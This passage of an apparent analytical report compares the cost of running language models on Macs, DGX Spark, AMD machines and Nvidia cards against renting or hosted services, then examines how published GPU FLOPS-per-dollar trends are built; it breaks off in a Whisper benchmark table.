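Apple reduces the delay between connected Macs with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one Mac read another's memory without involving the operating system each time. Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that RDMA cut the delay over Thunderbolt from about 300 microseconds to under 50. One M5 Ultra needs 33 milliseconds to read the 40 GB of Llama 3.3, while four would each read a quarter of it in about 8 milliseconds. At 300 microseconds each, 160 exchanges between the Macs would add 48 milliseconds, making four Macs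 slower than one. At 50 microseconds, the exchanges would add 8 milliseconds, and four Macs would be about twice as fast as one.

Larger models gain more, because reading takes up more of the time. If one Mac needed 100 milliseconds per token, four would need about 33, which agrees with Apple's claim of up to three times the speed from four machines. In Geerling's own test, four M3 Ultras reached 3.7 trillion operations a second on Linpack, a supercomputer benchmark, against 1.3 trillion for one. This is weaker evidence, because Linpack doesn't involve a language model and the test ran over ordinary Ethernet, since Linpack over Thunderbolt crashed the Macs.

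Different kinds of machines can also divide the work. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes how EXO Labs served an 8-billion-parameter model 2.8 times as fast by using a DGX Spark for prefill and an M3 Ultra for decode. The M5 Ultra's faster prefill removes much of the reason for doing this.

### DGX Spark and AMD's unified-memory machines

Other makers, such as Dell, sell computers with the same GB10 chip as the DGX Spark. AMD's counterpart is the Ryzen AI Max chip, nicknamed Strix Halo, used in machines such as the Framework Desktop. Both kinds of machine have large memories but modest memory bandwidth.

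Silicon Lab's *What to Buy for Local Inference?* summarises tests by the programmer known as antirez, who ran DeepSeek Flash on three 128 GB machines in July 2026. An M5 Max Mac generated about 37 tokens a second, and the DGX Spark and the Framework Desktop about 15 each. The Framework machine read prompts at 200 tokens a second, half the speed of the other two, but cost €3,000 to €3,500, compared with €5,000 for the DGX Spark and €6,000 to €7,000 for the Mac. If those prices include about 20% tax, the pre-tax prices in dollars are roughly the same figures.

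Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, reported that Nvidia struggled to keep the DGX Spark near its launch price as memory costs rose. In October, Nvidia introduced a version with half the memory, which starts at $4,999 according to Kampman (2026) in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. A similar sum bought twice as much memory in July. The smaller version is as fast as the larger one until it runs out of memory.

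### Gigabytes per dollar

The table covers complete systems at the prices above. The decode limit is for Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits, which requires reading 40 GB from memory per token. Measured speeds are for the models named.

| System | Memory | Price | GB per $1,000 | Decode limit (tokens/s) | Measured speed (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $8,200 | 3.9 | does not fit | 46.5 (Llama 70B, 3-bit) |
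| PC, two RTX 5090s | 64 GB | $14,800 | 4.3 | 45 | about 32 (estimate, Llama 70B) |
| PC, four RTX 5070 Tis | 64 GB | $6,400 | 10 | 22 | none |
| PC, RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | $10,100 | 9.5 | 45 | 179–221 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 GB | $5,499 | 17 | 30 | about 19 (estimate, Llama 70B) |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | $9,499 | 27 | 30 | 96.5 (Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, 6-bit) |
| Four linked M5 Ultras | 1,024 GB | $38,000 | 27 | up to 120 | up to 3 times one Mac (Apple) |
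| DGX Spark | 64 GB | $4,999 | 13 | 7 | none |
| DGX Spark, July price | 128 GB | $5,000 | 26 | 7 | 15 (DeepSeek Flash) |
| Framework Desktop, July price | 128 GB | $3,000–3,500 | 37–43 | 7 | 15 (DeepSeek Flash) |

The Framework Desktop offers the most memory per dollar, but it would run a large dense model at no more than 7 tokens a second. The M4 Pro, which has the same bandwidth, ran Llama 3.3 at 5.1 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines much better. The M5 Ultra with 256 GB offers less memory per dollar but has more than four times the bandwidth. It is the best compromise in the table for most buyers who need over 100 GB.

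For models between about 30 GB and 60 GB, the 96 GB Mac is the cheapest quick option. It costs $2,700 less than a PC with one RTX 5090 and can hold a 4-bit 70-billion-parameter model, which doesn't fit on the card. The RTX PRO 6000 costs almost twice as much as the Mac but should process prompts several times as fast, so it is the better choice for agents or several users.

### When a smaller model will do

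Extra memory has no value to a buyer whose model already fits. Tom's Hardware tested the M5 Ultra with a 27-billion-parameter model and noted that the model used far less than the machine's 256 GB. A buyer who runs only that model gets the same speed from the 96 GB machine and saves $4,000. Small machines can also run it at a usable pace. Voltgrid News reports 19.8 tokens a second for a single user on a $4,000 Corsair computer.

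Heavier quantisation is the cheapest way to fit a larger model, but it reduces accuracy. Pinggy notes that Kimi K2.7-Code needs 641 GB at 4 bits, which means two 512 GB Macs, but only 339 GB at 2 bits, which fits on one. *Silicon Showdown* describes 2- and 3-bit formats as known to weaken reasoning but doesn't score the models' answers, so its figures of 46.5 and 76.1 tokens a second for the RTX 5090 don't show whether the faster versions were good enough. A buyer can find out by renting a large GPU for an afternoon and giving both versions the same real tasks.

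A newer model may be better than a larger one. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that a MacBook Pro could run. That model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. Llama 3.3 70B would score about 20, so paying for 64 GB or more just to run it makes little sense in late 2026. However, the best open models still require a laptop with a lot of memory, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that scored 47.

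Slow offloading can also be acceptable when nobody is waiting for the output. At 2.3 tokens a second, an RTX 5090 generates about 66,000 tokens in eight hours, enough to summarise a few hundred short documents overnight. Someone who already owns the card and only occasionally needs a 70-billion-parameter model can run it this way without buying more hardware. llama.cpp can also stream weights from a solid-state drive when a model is bigger than the computer's memory, but a drive that reads 10 GB/s would take four seconds to supply 40 GB of weights for each token.

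## Working out the cost of a finished job

A buyer ultimately pays for results, such as a million tokens of text or a trained model. Turning a machine's price into a price per result takes two formulas:

**Hourly cost = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ hours used + power × electricity price**

**Cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens written per hour**

For a training run or a set of images, the second step is to multiply the hourly cost by the hours the job takes.

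The hours used are the machine's lifetime multiplied by its duty cycle, the share of that time it spends working. Three years contain 26,280 hours. At a 5% duty cycle, a machine works for 1,314 of them, or 72 minutes a day, which is heavy use for one person. At 80%, it works for 21,024 hours, or about 19 hours a day, which requires a queue of jobs that runs through the night.

### One model on four machines

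This example uses Qwen3.6-27B in the 19 GB version that Hessling tested, answering one request at a time. The RTX 5090 wrote 52 to 55 tokens a second, and the earlier estimate for the M5 Ultra was 42 to 46. An H100 needs 5.7 milliseconds to read 19 GB. If other work takes the same 6 to 8 milliseconds per token, the H100 writes about 80 tokens a second. The RTX PRO 6000 has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090, so it should match its speed.

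The buyer pays $8,200 for the RTX 5090 PC or $5,499 for the Mac Studio, keeps it for three years and sells it for 30% of the price. Electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. The PC draws 500 W and the Mac 200 W, a cautious guess given that the AI bench put an M3 Ultra at 70 W. At a 5% duty cycle, the PC costs:

**($8,200 − $2,460) ÷ 1,314 + 0.5 × $0.12 = $4.43 an hour**

At 54 tokens a second, it generates 0.194 million tokens an hour. At $4.43 an hour, a million tokens cost $4.43 ÷ 0.194, or about $22.80. The H100 rents for $3.25 an hour, as in the training comparison. Luo and colleagues found the RTX PRO 6000 for $1.89 an hour on a public rental platform in August 2026.

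| Machine | Tokens per second | Hourly cost, 5% | Per million tokens, 5% | Hourly cost, 80% | Per million tokens, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5090, owned | 54 | $4.43 | $22.80 | $0.33 | $1.71 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, owned | 44 (estimate) | $2.95 | $18.60 | $0.21 | $1.31 |
| H100, rented | 80 (estimate) | $3.25 | $11.30 | $3.25 | $11.30 |
| RTX PRO 6000, rented | 54 (estimate) | $1.89 | $9.70 | $1.89 | $9.70 |

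The duty cycle changes an owned machine's cost per token by a factor of 13 or 14, far more than the choice between the PC and the Mac does. Each rented machine costs the same per token at both duty cycles, provided the customer pays only while the work is running.

### The break-even duty cycle

Buying and renting cost the same at this duty cycle:

**Break-even = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ (lifetime hours × (rent − electricity cost per hour))**

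If the rented machine is faster, its rent must first be divided by its speed advantage. The RTX 5090 PC breaks even with a rented RTX PRO 6000, which is equally fast, when it is in use 12% of the time ($5,740 ÷ (26,280 × $1.83)), and with an H100 at 10%. The Mac breaks even at 10% against the RTX PRO 6000 and 8% against the H100. Buying is therefore cheaper only for someone who keeps a machine generating text for more than two or three hours a day.

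The PC's figure would rise from 12% to 17% if the PC had no resale value, and fall to about 5% if the card could be bought at its $1,999 list price.

The break-even is much higher for training and for reading long prompts, where arithmetic limits speed. An H100 has 4.7 times the BF16 peak of an RTX 5090 and about nine times that of a 64-core M5 Ultra. If each machine reached the same share of its peak, the PC would break even against the H100 at about 35% and the Mac at about 45%. The Mac's real figure is probably higher, because Macs have reached a lower share of their peak in training.

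Rental companies charge by the hour, whether or not the GPU is busy. A person who chats with a model for an hour might have the GPU generating text for only 12 minutes, which makes the rented tokens five times as expensive as in the table. Software agents keep a GPU busy for more of the time because they work unattended. Viticci, who called the M5 Ultra a dream machine for local agents, used it to run personal assistants, and someone who does the same could easily pass 10%.

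### What a hosted service charges

The other option is to pay a company that already runs the model and charges by the token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists August 2025 prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services.

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.035 | $0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.10 | $0.45 |
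| gpt-oss-20b | $0.03 | $0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.15 | $0.60 |

Qwen3-32B is the closest in size to the 27-billion-weight model in the example. At $0.45 per million output tokens, it costs about a third as much as the Mac at an 80% duty cycle and 1/40th as much as the Mac at 5%. Neither owned machine generates enough tokens to be cheaper when it answers one request at a time, even if it runs continuously. The prices are more than a year old, but they would have to triple to change the result at 80%.

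Apple (2026) promotes the Mac Studio as a way to run large models "without counting tokens or worrying about rising cloud costs". The machine costs $5,499, which would buy 12 billion output tokens at the hosted price. The Mac would take almost nine years to generate that many running nonstop.

Hosted services are cheap because they batch requests from many customers. An H100 rented at $3.25 an hour has to write 7.2 million tokens an hour, or 2,000 a second, to cover its rent at $0.45 per million output tokens. That is 25 times the speed a single user gets from it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated the cost of a token as the GPU time it takes multiplied by the rent. Assuming an H100 at $2 an hour, he found that services running Meta's Llama 3 models charged less than twice their GPU cost, so their low prices probably reflect efficiency rather than losses.

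An owner can batch requests too, but a household or small office rarely has enough of them. In oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B-UD*, a test shared by a Mac owner, an M5 Max generated 19.4 tokens a second for one request and a total of 36.2 for four at once. If batching sped up the M5 Ultra by the same proportion, its cost at an 80% duty cycle would fall from $1.31 to $0.70 per million tokens, still above the hosted price.

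### Consumer cards under load

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested what happens when there are enough requests. They asked whether small and medium-sized companies could replace hosted services with Nvidia's consumer cards. They rented RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti and 5090 cards, singly and in pairs, through the marketplace Vast.ai and ran four open models with vLLM. Their 79 configurations covered questions about long documents, short chat requests, and agent work.

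The agent test used Qwen3-8B in Nvidia's 4-bit format, with prompts averaging 2,048 tokens and answers of up to 512. Each request went at random to one of three fine-tuned versions of the model. The table shows results for one RTX 5090. The last three columns are new calculations for a complete PC with a $1,600 host, a three-year life and 30% resale value. They add 30% to the card's measured energy to account for the rest of the computer.

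| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Wait for first token | Card energy per million tokens | Cost per million, 80%, card at $2,000 | Cost per million, 80%, card at $6,599 | Cost per million, 5%, card at $6,599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 889 | 0.12 s | 83 Wh | $0.050 | $0.098 | $1.38 |
| 32 | 1,304 | 0.20 s | 64 Wh | $0.036 | $0.068 | $0.94 |
| 64 | 1,683 | 0.41 s | 54 Wh | $0.028 | $0.053 | $0.73 |

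Quadrupling the number of requests raised total output by 89% and cut energy per token by 35%. Each user's speed fell from 58 to 28 tokens a second, which is still faster than most people read.

A hosted service would charge for the prompts as well as the answers. With about four input tokens for each output token, hosted Qwen3-8B costs $0.138 + 4 × $0.035, or $0.28 per million output tokens. The PC is much cheaper than that at an 80% duty cycle and much more expensive at 5%, even at November's card price. It breaks even at 13% with 64 requests at once and at 26% with 16. A 13% duty cycle means handling 64 simultaneous requests for more than three hours every day for three years.

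Short chat requests suit the card better. With 128 requests at once, it generated about 6,800 tokens a second, and the PC would match the hosted price at a duty cycle of about 5%. Long documents were much slower, with output falling to 411 tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts and 94 for 32,000-token prompts.

Knoop and Holtmann conclude that running a model on these cards costs $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, 40 to 200 times less than cheap hosted models. That range covers electricity only. They estimate that the hardware adds $0.01 to $0.05 per million tokens when its price is spread over two years, but a $2,000 card would have to generate more than 600 tokens a second continuously for those two years to reach $0.05.

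Their break-even times are also shorter than a buyer could expect now. Their abstract gives less than four months at 30 million tokens a day. Their calculation for the RTX 5090 gives 292 days against GPT-5 nano, a cheap OpenAI model that cost $0.23 per million tokens with equal input and output. At $8,200 for a complete PC, the same calculation gives about 1,200 days, or 3.3 years. Against the hosted price of Qwen3-8B, the model that ran on the card, it takes almost nine years. Breaking even takes this long because the volume is low. With equal numbers of input and output tokens, the card can finish a day's 30 million in about 37 minutes, so it sits idle for more than 97% of the time.

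Late-2026 prices also change which card is the best buy. Knoop and Holtmann ranked the cards by output per $1,000 on short requests, using prices of $500, $900 and $2,000.

| Card | Tokens per second | Per $1,000, original prices | Per $1,000, late-2026 card price | Per $1,000, complete PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 2,114 | 4,228 | | |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 3,554 | 3,949 | 2,964 | 1,269 |
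| RTX 5090 | 6,809 | 3,404 | 1,032 | 830 |

The RTX 5070 Ti's lead over the RTX 5090 grows from 16% to almost threefold for bare cards, and to about 50% for complete PCs. The RTX 5060 Ti would beat the 5070 Ti as a bare card at any price below about $710. In a new PC it could hardly beat the 5070 Ti at any price, because the $1,600 host costs almost as much as the whole PC could cost before losing to the 5070 Ti.

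Waiting time limits the cheaper cards. On the agent test, the RTX 5070 Ti began answering within a quarter of a second with 16 requests, but with 32 the wait rose to 7 seconds. If the first token has to arrive within a second, a PC with this card can serve 661 tokens a second. At an 80% duty cycle, that costs $0.053 per million tokens, the same as the RTX 5090 PC with 64 requests.

Two RTX 5090s together were 11% slower than one on the agent test with 64 requests, because they had to exchange data over PCIe within every layer. If a model fits on one card, a buyer with two would do better to run a separate copy on each.

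### Electricity and energy per answer

Electricity is a small part of the cost at ordinary rates. Knoop and Holtmann take $0.12 per kilowatt-hour as the American commercial average and put the highest European rates, in Germany and Italy, at about $0.40.

| Machine | Price less resale | Electricity, 5%, $0.12 | Electricity, 80%, $0.12 | Electricity, 80%, $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5090, 500 W | $5,740 | $79 | $1,261 | $4,205 |
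| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 200 W | $3,849 | $32 | $505 | $1,682 |

Over three years, a light user saves $47 from the Mac's lower power draw and about $1,900 from its lower price. In that time, running a machine costs nearly as much as buying it only if it works most of the day on expensive electricity.

A machine that is rarely busy can use more electricity idling than working. A PC that idles at 70 W, is never switched off and is busy 5% of the time would use about $210 of electricity while idle over three years.

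For a single user, the Mac also uses less energy, about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per million tokens on the assumptions above, compared with about 2.6 for the RTX 5090 PC. Consumer cards become more efficient under heavy load, as the agent test shows, and datacentre chips gain even more.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, compared the energy efficiency of local and datacentre hardware. They ran more than 20 open models on eight types of accelerator, using a million chat and reasoning questions. Their measure, intelligence per watt, is the share of questions a model answers correctly divided by the power the chip draws. Intelligence per joule divides by the energy used instead, so finishing faster also raises the score.

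Nvidia's B200, a datacentre Blackwell chip, had 1.4 times the M4 Max's intelligence per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its intelligence per joule on the same models. Each chip answered one question at a time, which is normal for a Mac but wasteful for a B200. When the B200 answered 64 questions at once, its intelligence per joule rose another 11- to 20-fold, because its power draw rose only from 255 W to 883 W.

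The single-question comparison may be unfair to the Mac. With Qwen3-8B, which answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, the M4 Max's accuracy per watt was 0.00163, implying a draw of about 350 W. Elsewhere, the study gives 145 W as the lowest power rating among its machines, which can only be the Mac's. At 145 W, the M4 Max would slightly beat the B200 per joule on that model. With gpt-oss-120b, the implied draw is about 170 W, closer to the rating, and the B200 would still lead by a factor of about 1.4. The advantage of a busy B200 is too large for this problem to reverse.

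The differences in electricity cost are small. In the study, an answer from Qwen3-8B took about 15,000 joules on the M4 Max and 6,400 on the B200. Someone who asks 100 questions a day would spend about $18 a year on electricity with the M4 Max and $8 with the B200.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated sending easy questions to small models on a Mac and hard ones to a large model in a datacentre. Choosing the right model 80% of the time cut costs by 59%. But they calculated the costs from hosted prices, which are lower for small models wherever they run, so the saving isn't evidence that buying a Mac pays off.

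### What the formula leaves out

**Resale value.** The 30% is a guess, and the memory shortage makes it unusually risky. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $2,250 in September 2025 and sold it a year later for half the price of a new one would have made about $1,000. Someone who buys one at $6,599 would lose most of the card's value if prices returned to list.

**Licence terms.** Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence allows people to use GeForce software only on cards they own. The software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", and the licence also forbids commercial hosting services. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017), the datacentre ban dates from 2017 and initially exempted cryptocurrency mining. The restriction applies to the driver, but the card is of little use without one.

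The 2025 licence does not define "datacenter", so a company with a rack of RTX 5090s in its own server room can't tell from the text whether it complies. The hosting ban also affects the duty cycle, because the owner of an RTX 5090 has no clear right to rent it out when it would otherwise be idle, as the owner of an H100 can. Vast.ai nevertheless had RTX 5090s for Knoop and Holtmann to rent.

Clusters have a further problem, because the licence kept Luo and colleagues from publishing details of one of the driver changes that sped up their RTX 5090 cluster.

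A PC that draws 500 W heats the room like a small electric heater, and its fans make noise as they remove that heat from the case. With a rented GPU, the heat and noise are somewhere else. Tom's Hardware lists quietness among the M5 Ultra Mac Studio's strengths, which matters for a machine that runs all day on a desk.

**Reliability.** A rental company replaces a GPU that breaks, while an owner has to wait for a repair and pay for it once the warranty has run out. If an RTX 5090 had a 3% chance a year of such a failure, the expected cost would be about $200 a year. A PC owner can replace the card alone, but the Mac's memory and storage are fixed, so a serious fault or a need for more memory may mean replacing the whole machine.

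**Privacy.** A company that handles medical or legal records may not be allowed to send them to a hosted service. The formula gives the cost of keeping that data in-house, though not the value of doing so. At a 5% duty cycle, the Mac in the example costs about $3,880 over three years and generates 208 million tokens, which a hosted service would sell for about $94. Keeping the data in-house therefore costs about $105 a month more than using the hosted service.

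**Other uses.** A Mac or gaming PC is also a general-purpose computer. For someone who would otherwise buy the $2,499 Mac Studio, the $5,499 model costs $3,000 more, or about $10 per million tokens at a 5% duty cycle, which is roughly the same as renting. For someone who already owns the machine, the only added cost is electricity, at about $0.15 per million tokens on the Mac and $0.31 on the RTX 5090 PC. Both are less than the hosted price of $0.45, but if electricity cost $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the hosted service would be cheaper than the electricity for either machine.

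## Checking a published FLOPS-per-dollar figure

Published FLOPS-per-dollar figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because people choose different FLOPS and dollar figures to divide. A reader can identify those choices by asking seven questions.

1. Which number format does the figure use, and which circuits does it count? An H100 has 15 times as many peak FLOPS in BF16 as in FP32.
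2. Is the speed a peak or a measurement? If someone measured it, what software did they run?
3. Whose price is it, and when did they pay it?
4. Does the price cover a bare card or module, or a complete system?
5. Which chips did the publisher leave out?
6. Did the publisher adjust prices for inflation, and with which index?
7. Does every chip count equally, or do widely sold chips count for more?

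The questions about selection, inflation and sales matter mainly for averages and trends. The number format alone can make a single figure misleading. One table in the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS in FP16 for $30,603, or 65 billion FLOPS per dollar, and the RTX 4090 at 82.58 TFLOPS in FP8 for $1,600, or 52 billion.

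Both speeds in the table are mislabelled. The H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS in FP16 only with sparsity, and its dense peak is about 990. The RTX 4090's 82.58 TFLOPS is the FP32 speed of its shader cores, and its BF16 peak is about 165. At the same prices, the dense 16-bit peaks give 32 billion FLOPS per dollar for the H100 and 103 billion for the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 is therefore ahead by a factor of about three, whereas the table has the H100 ahead by 25%.

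### Early estimates of the trend

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of a given peak speed was falling tenfold about every 17 years in FP32, every 10 years in FP16, and every 5 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds, the operation that Tensor Cores perform. At those rates, performance per dollar doubled every 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years, respectively. AI Impacts suggested that 16-bit arithmetic was catching up as designers gave it more of the chip. If so, the fastest rate could not last.

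The type of price also changed the result. The price of FP32 performance fell tenfold in about 12.5 years based on release prices, but took 17 years based on the prices that shops and resellers charged. Different starting dates explain only about a year of the gap. AI Impacts preferred the selling prices, which covered 352 GPUs, and discarded the cheapest 5% of listings because they often reflected a handful of cards. Selling prices rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs, but leaving out the years after 2016 only reduced the 17 years to 16.

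Epoch AI's 2022 study covered 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each model's peak FP32 performance by its price and fitted trends to several groups of GPUs.

| Group | Models | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| GPUs used in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
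| Top GPUs in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| GPUs with an FP16 figure, counted in FP16 | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

The gap between 2.07 and 2.95 years is weaker evidence than it looks. The machine-learning group has only 26 models, and its interval includes 2.95. Epoch AI also suspected that research labs had bought better GPUs over time, which would make this group improve faster than the hardware. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and called anything below two years or above three implausible.

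The study doesn't mention an inflation adjustment. Inflation averaged about 2% a year over the period, so if the prices were unadjusted, correcting them would shorten the overall doubling time from 2.46 years to about 2.3. The choice of number format has a much larger effect. In a follow-up study, Epoch AI found that GPUs with matrix units were about eight times as fast when using those units in FP16 as when using their ordinary units in FP32, and warned that FP32 figures are therefore biased against machine-learning chips.

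The follow-up named AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX as the best chip per dollar in FP32, and the RTX 4090 as about ten times better in INT4, a format for 4-bit whole numbers. The FP32 result depends on whether one counts dual issue, which doubles the AMD card's figure. At its $999 launch price, the AMD card provides 61 billion FLOPS per dollar with dual issue and 31 billion without, compared with 52 billion for the RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,599. Epoch AI gives 4.2 exaFLOP per dollar over two years for the AMD card, which is equivalent to 67 billion FLOPS per dollar, so it must have used the doubled count.

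### Three series that don't fit together

Readers today are more likely to encounter one of two newer series. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts GPUs used to train models with more than a billion parameters, as well as GPUs designed specifically for machine learning. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis tracks how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

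| | Epoch AI, 2022 | Our World in Data | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | FP32 peak | FP32 peak, without matrix units | Peak Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is speed times bits |
| Price | One per model | Release price | Typical sale price, or production cost for Google and Amazon |
| Chips | 470 GPUs, many of them consumer cards | GPUs linked to machine learning | 24 datacentre accelerators |
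| Inflation | No adjustment mentioned | 2024 dollars | Late-2025 dollars |
| Weighting | Every model counts once | Every chip appears separately | By spending |
| Result | Doubling every 2.07 to 2.95 years, by group | No single rate | Up 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years |

Our World in Data takes its speeds and prices from Epoch AI's dataset, where FP32 speeds exclude matrix units and release prices ignore bulk discounts. It adjusts the prices with the US consumer price index because no index covers AI hardware specifically. It notes that real performance may be higher than its chart shows, since modern training uses shorter number formats.

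This choice of number format can hide a generation of progress. The table below uses a release price of $15,000 for the A100, the 2023 price of $30,000 for the H100, and about $37,000 for the GB200, without adjusting for inflation. The GB200's FP32 speed is an estimate.

| Chip | FP32 (billion FLOPS per dollar) | BF16 (billion FLOPS per dollar) | TPP (billion bit-operations per second per dollar) |
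|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.3 | 21 | 333 |
| H100 | 2.2 | 33 | 527 |
| GB200 | 2.2 | 68 | 1,080 |

From the A100 to the H100, FP32, BF16 and TPP per dollar all rose by 60% to 70%. From the H100 to the GB200, BF16 and TPP per dollar doubled while FP32 per dollar didn't change. An FP32 chart would therefore show no gain from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which accounts for most of the growth in the 2026 analysis.

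The same table shows why nobody can extend the 2022 line with the 2026 data. Multiplying the A100's FP32 FLOPS by 32 gives about 620 trillion bit-operations a second, but its TPP is about 5,000 trillion because TPP counts the Tensor Cores. Joining the two series would create an eightfold jump due only to the change in measure.

Prices don't match across the datasets either. Epoch AI lists the A100 at $15,000 in 2020, which is about $19,000 in 2025 dollars. The price implied by the 2026 analysis is about $12,600 in the same dollars. The lower price may be closer to what large buyers paid in 2023, but using it raises the chip's FLOPS per dollar by half.

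### How spending moves the average

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the TPP of all the chips sold and divides it by the total buyers spent on them. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 |
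| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | $9.0 |

The average ratio is 2.3 when the rows are weighted by spending. It would be 3.0 if each row counted equally, because the two best ratios belong to chips that account for little of the spending.

The average can rise without any chip getting cheaper. Blackwell chips went from none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% by the end of 2025, and the average roughly doubled as buyers switched. Before the switch, it had grown by only 6% a year. The 49% annual growth rate is the slope of a line through both periods, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Adjusting for inflation makes less difference, since the rate is 45% without it.

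Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap mainly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's profit. If Google sold the TPU v6e at 2.5 times that cost, a gross margin of 60%, its performance per dollar would match the GB300's. Trainium2 would match the GB300 at 1.9 times its cost.

Removing both chips lowers the 2025 average only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.2, although the "Other" row still contains older TPUs. The effect could grow, because TPU sales are rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If later updates keep pricing TPUs at cost, the average will rise as spending moves to Google's chips, even if outside customers get no more computing power per dollar.

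Other recent estimates for datacentre chips are lower than 49% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, covered chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. FP16 speed, including Tensor Cores, doubled every 1.43 years, and release prices doubled about every 5 years. If both rates describe the same chips, performance per dollar doubled about every two years, or grew about 41% a year. The team criticises earlier studies for giving rarely used chips too much weight, and for comparing FP16 on old chips with FP4 on new ones, which it calculates nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. TPP avoids part of the problem of mixed precisions by weighting each operation by its number of bits.

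An older Epoch AI series divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so its price per GPU included a share of the processors and the links between GPUs. It adjusted for inflation with a data-industry price index instead of consumer prices. Around that time, Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips were becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, or doubling every 2.6 years. The newer 49% figure uses different prices, years and weights, so it is not a correction of the 30% figure.

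None of these rates applies to consumer cards in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% a year in November, but the underlying sales data stop at the end of 2025. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the RTX 5090 fell from 84 to 32 billion FLOPS per dollar, a drop of more than 60%. Growth of 49% from the 2025 figure would have given 125 billion, about four times the actual value.

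All three series also use peak arithmetic speed, so they don't reflect improvements in memory or in the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that includes both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Apple silicon is missing

Epoch AI's 2022 study covers only AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips, and its 2026 analysis of 24 accelerators includes no Apple chips. The Our World in Data chart almost certainly has none either. According to Epoch AI, the dataset behind it covers GPUs and TPUs that developers used to train a notable model or that major cloud companies rent out for machine learning. Macs are not used in either way to any significant extent.

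Because of this gap, anyone who wants a trend for Apple has to build one from Apple's prices and independent speed tests. The gap isn't evidence about whether Macs are good value, and the answer will depend on the number format. The cheapest Mac Studio had a 32-core M4 Max for $1,999 in 2025 and has a 32-core M5 Max for $2,499 in 2026. At the M4's clock speed of 1.47 GHz, the older machine's FP32 peak is about 12 TFLOPS, or 6 billion FLOPS per dollar. The newer one provides about 5 billion in FP32, so by the Our World in Data chart's method, the Mac Studio's performance per dollar fell.

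Counting the new matrix units reverses that. Peak AI compute rose more than fourfold while the price rose 25%, so compute per dollar roughly tripled. These figures are for complete computers, so they are not directly comparable with those for the bare GPUs in any of the three series.

### The Mac that matched an RTX 4090

In December 2023, an AppleInsider headline presented Apple's M3 Pro as a competitor to the RTX 4090 at transcribing speech. The article contained no result for an M3 Pro, as a reader pointed out in the comments. Its source was a blog post by the developer Oliver Wehrens, *Whisper* (2023), which timed OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on a ten-minute recording.

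| Machine | Software | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Standard Python version of Whisper | 186 s |
| M1 Pro, 16 GPU cores | Apple's MLX example | 216 s |
| M2 Ultra, 76 GPU cores | MLX, presumably | 95 s |
| M3 Max, 40 GPU cores | MLX, presumably | 100 s |
| RTX 4090 | insanely-fast-whisper | 8 s |
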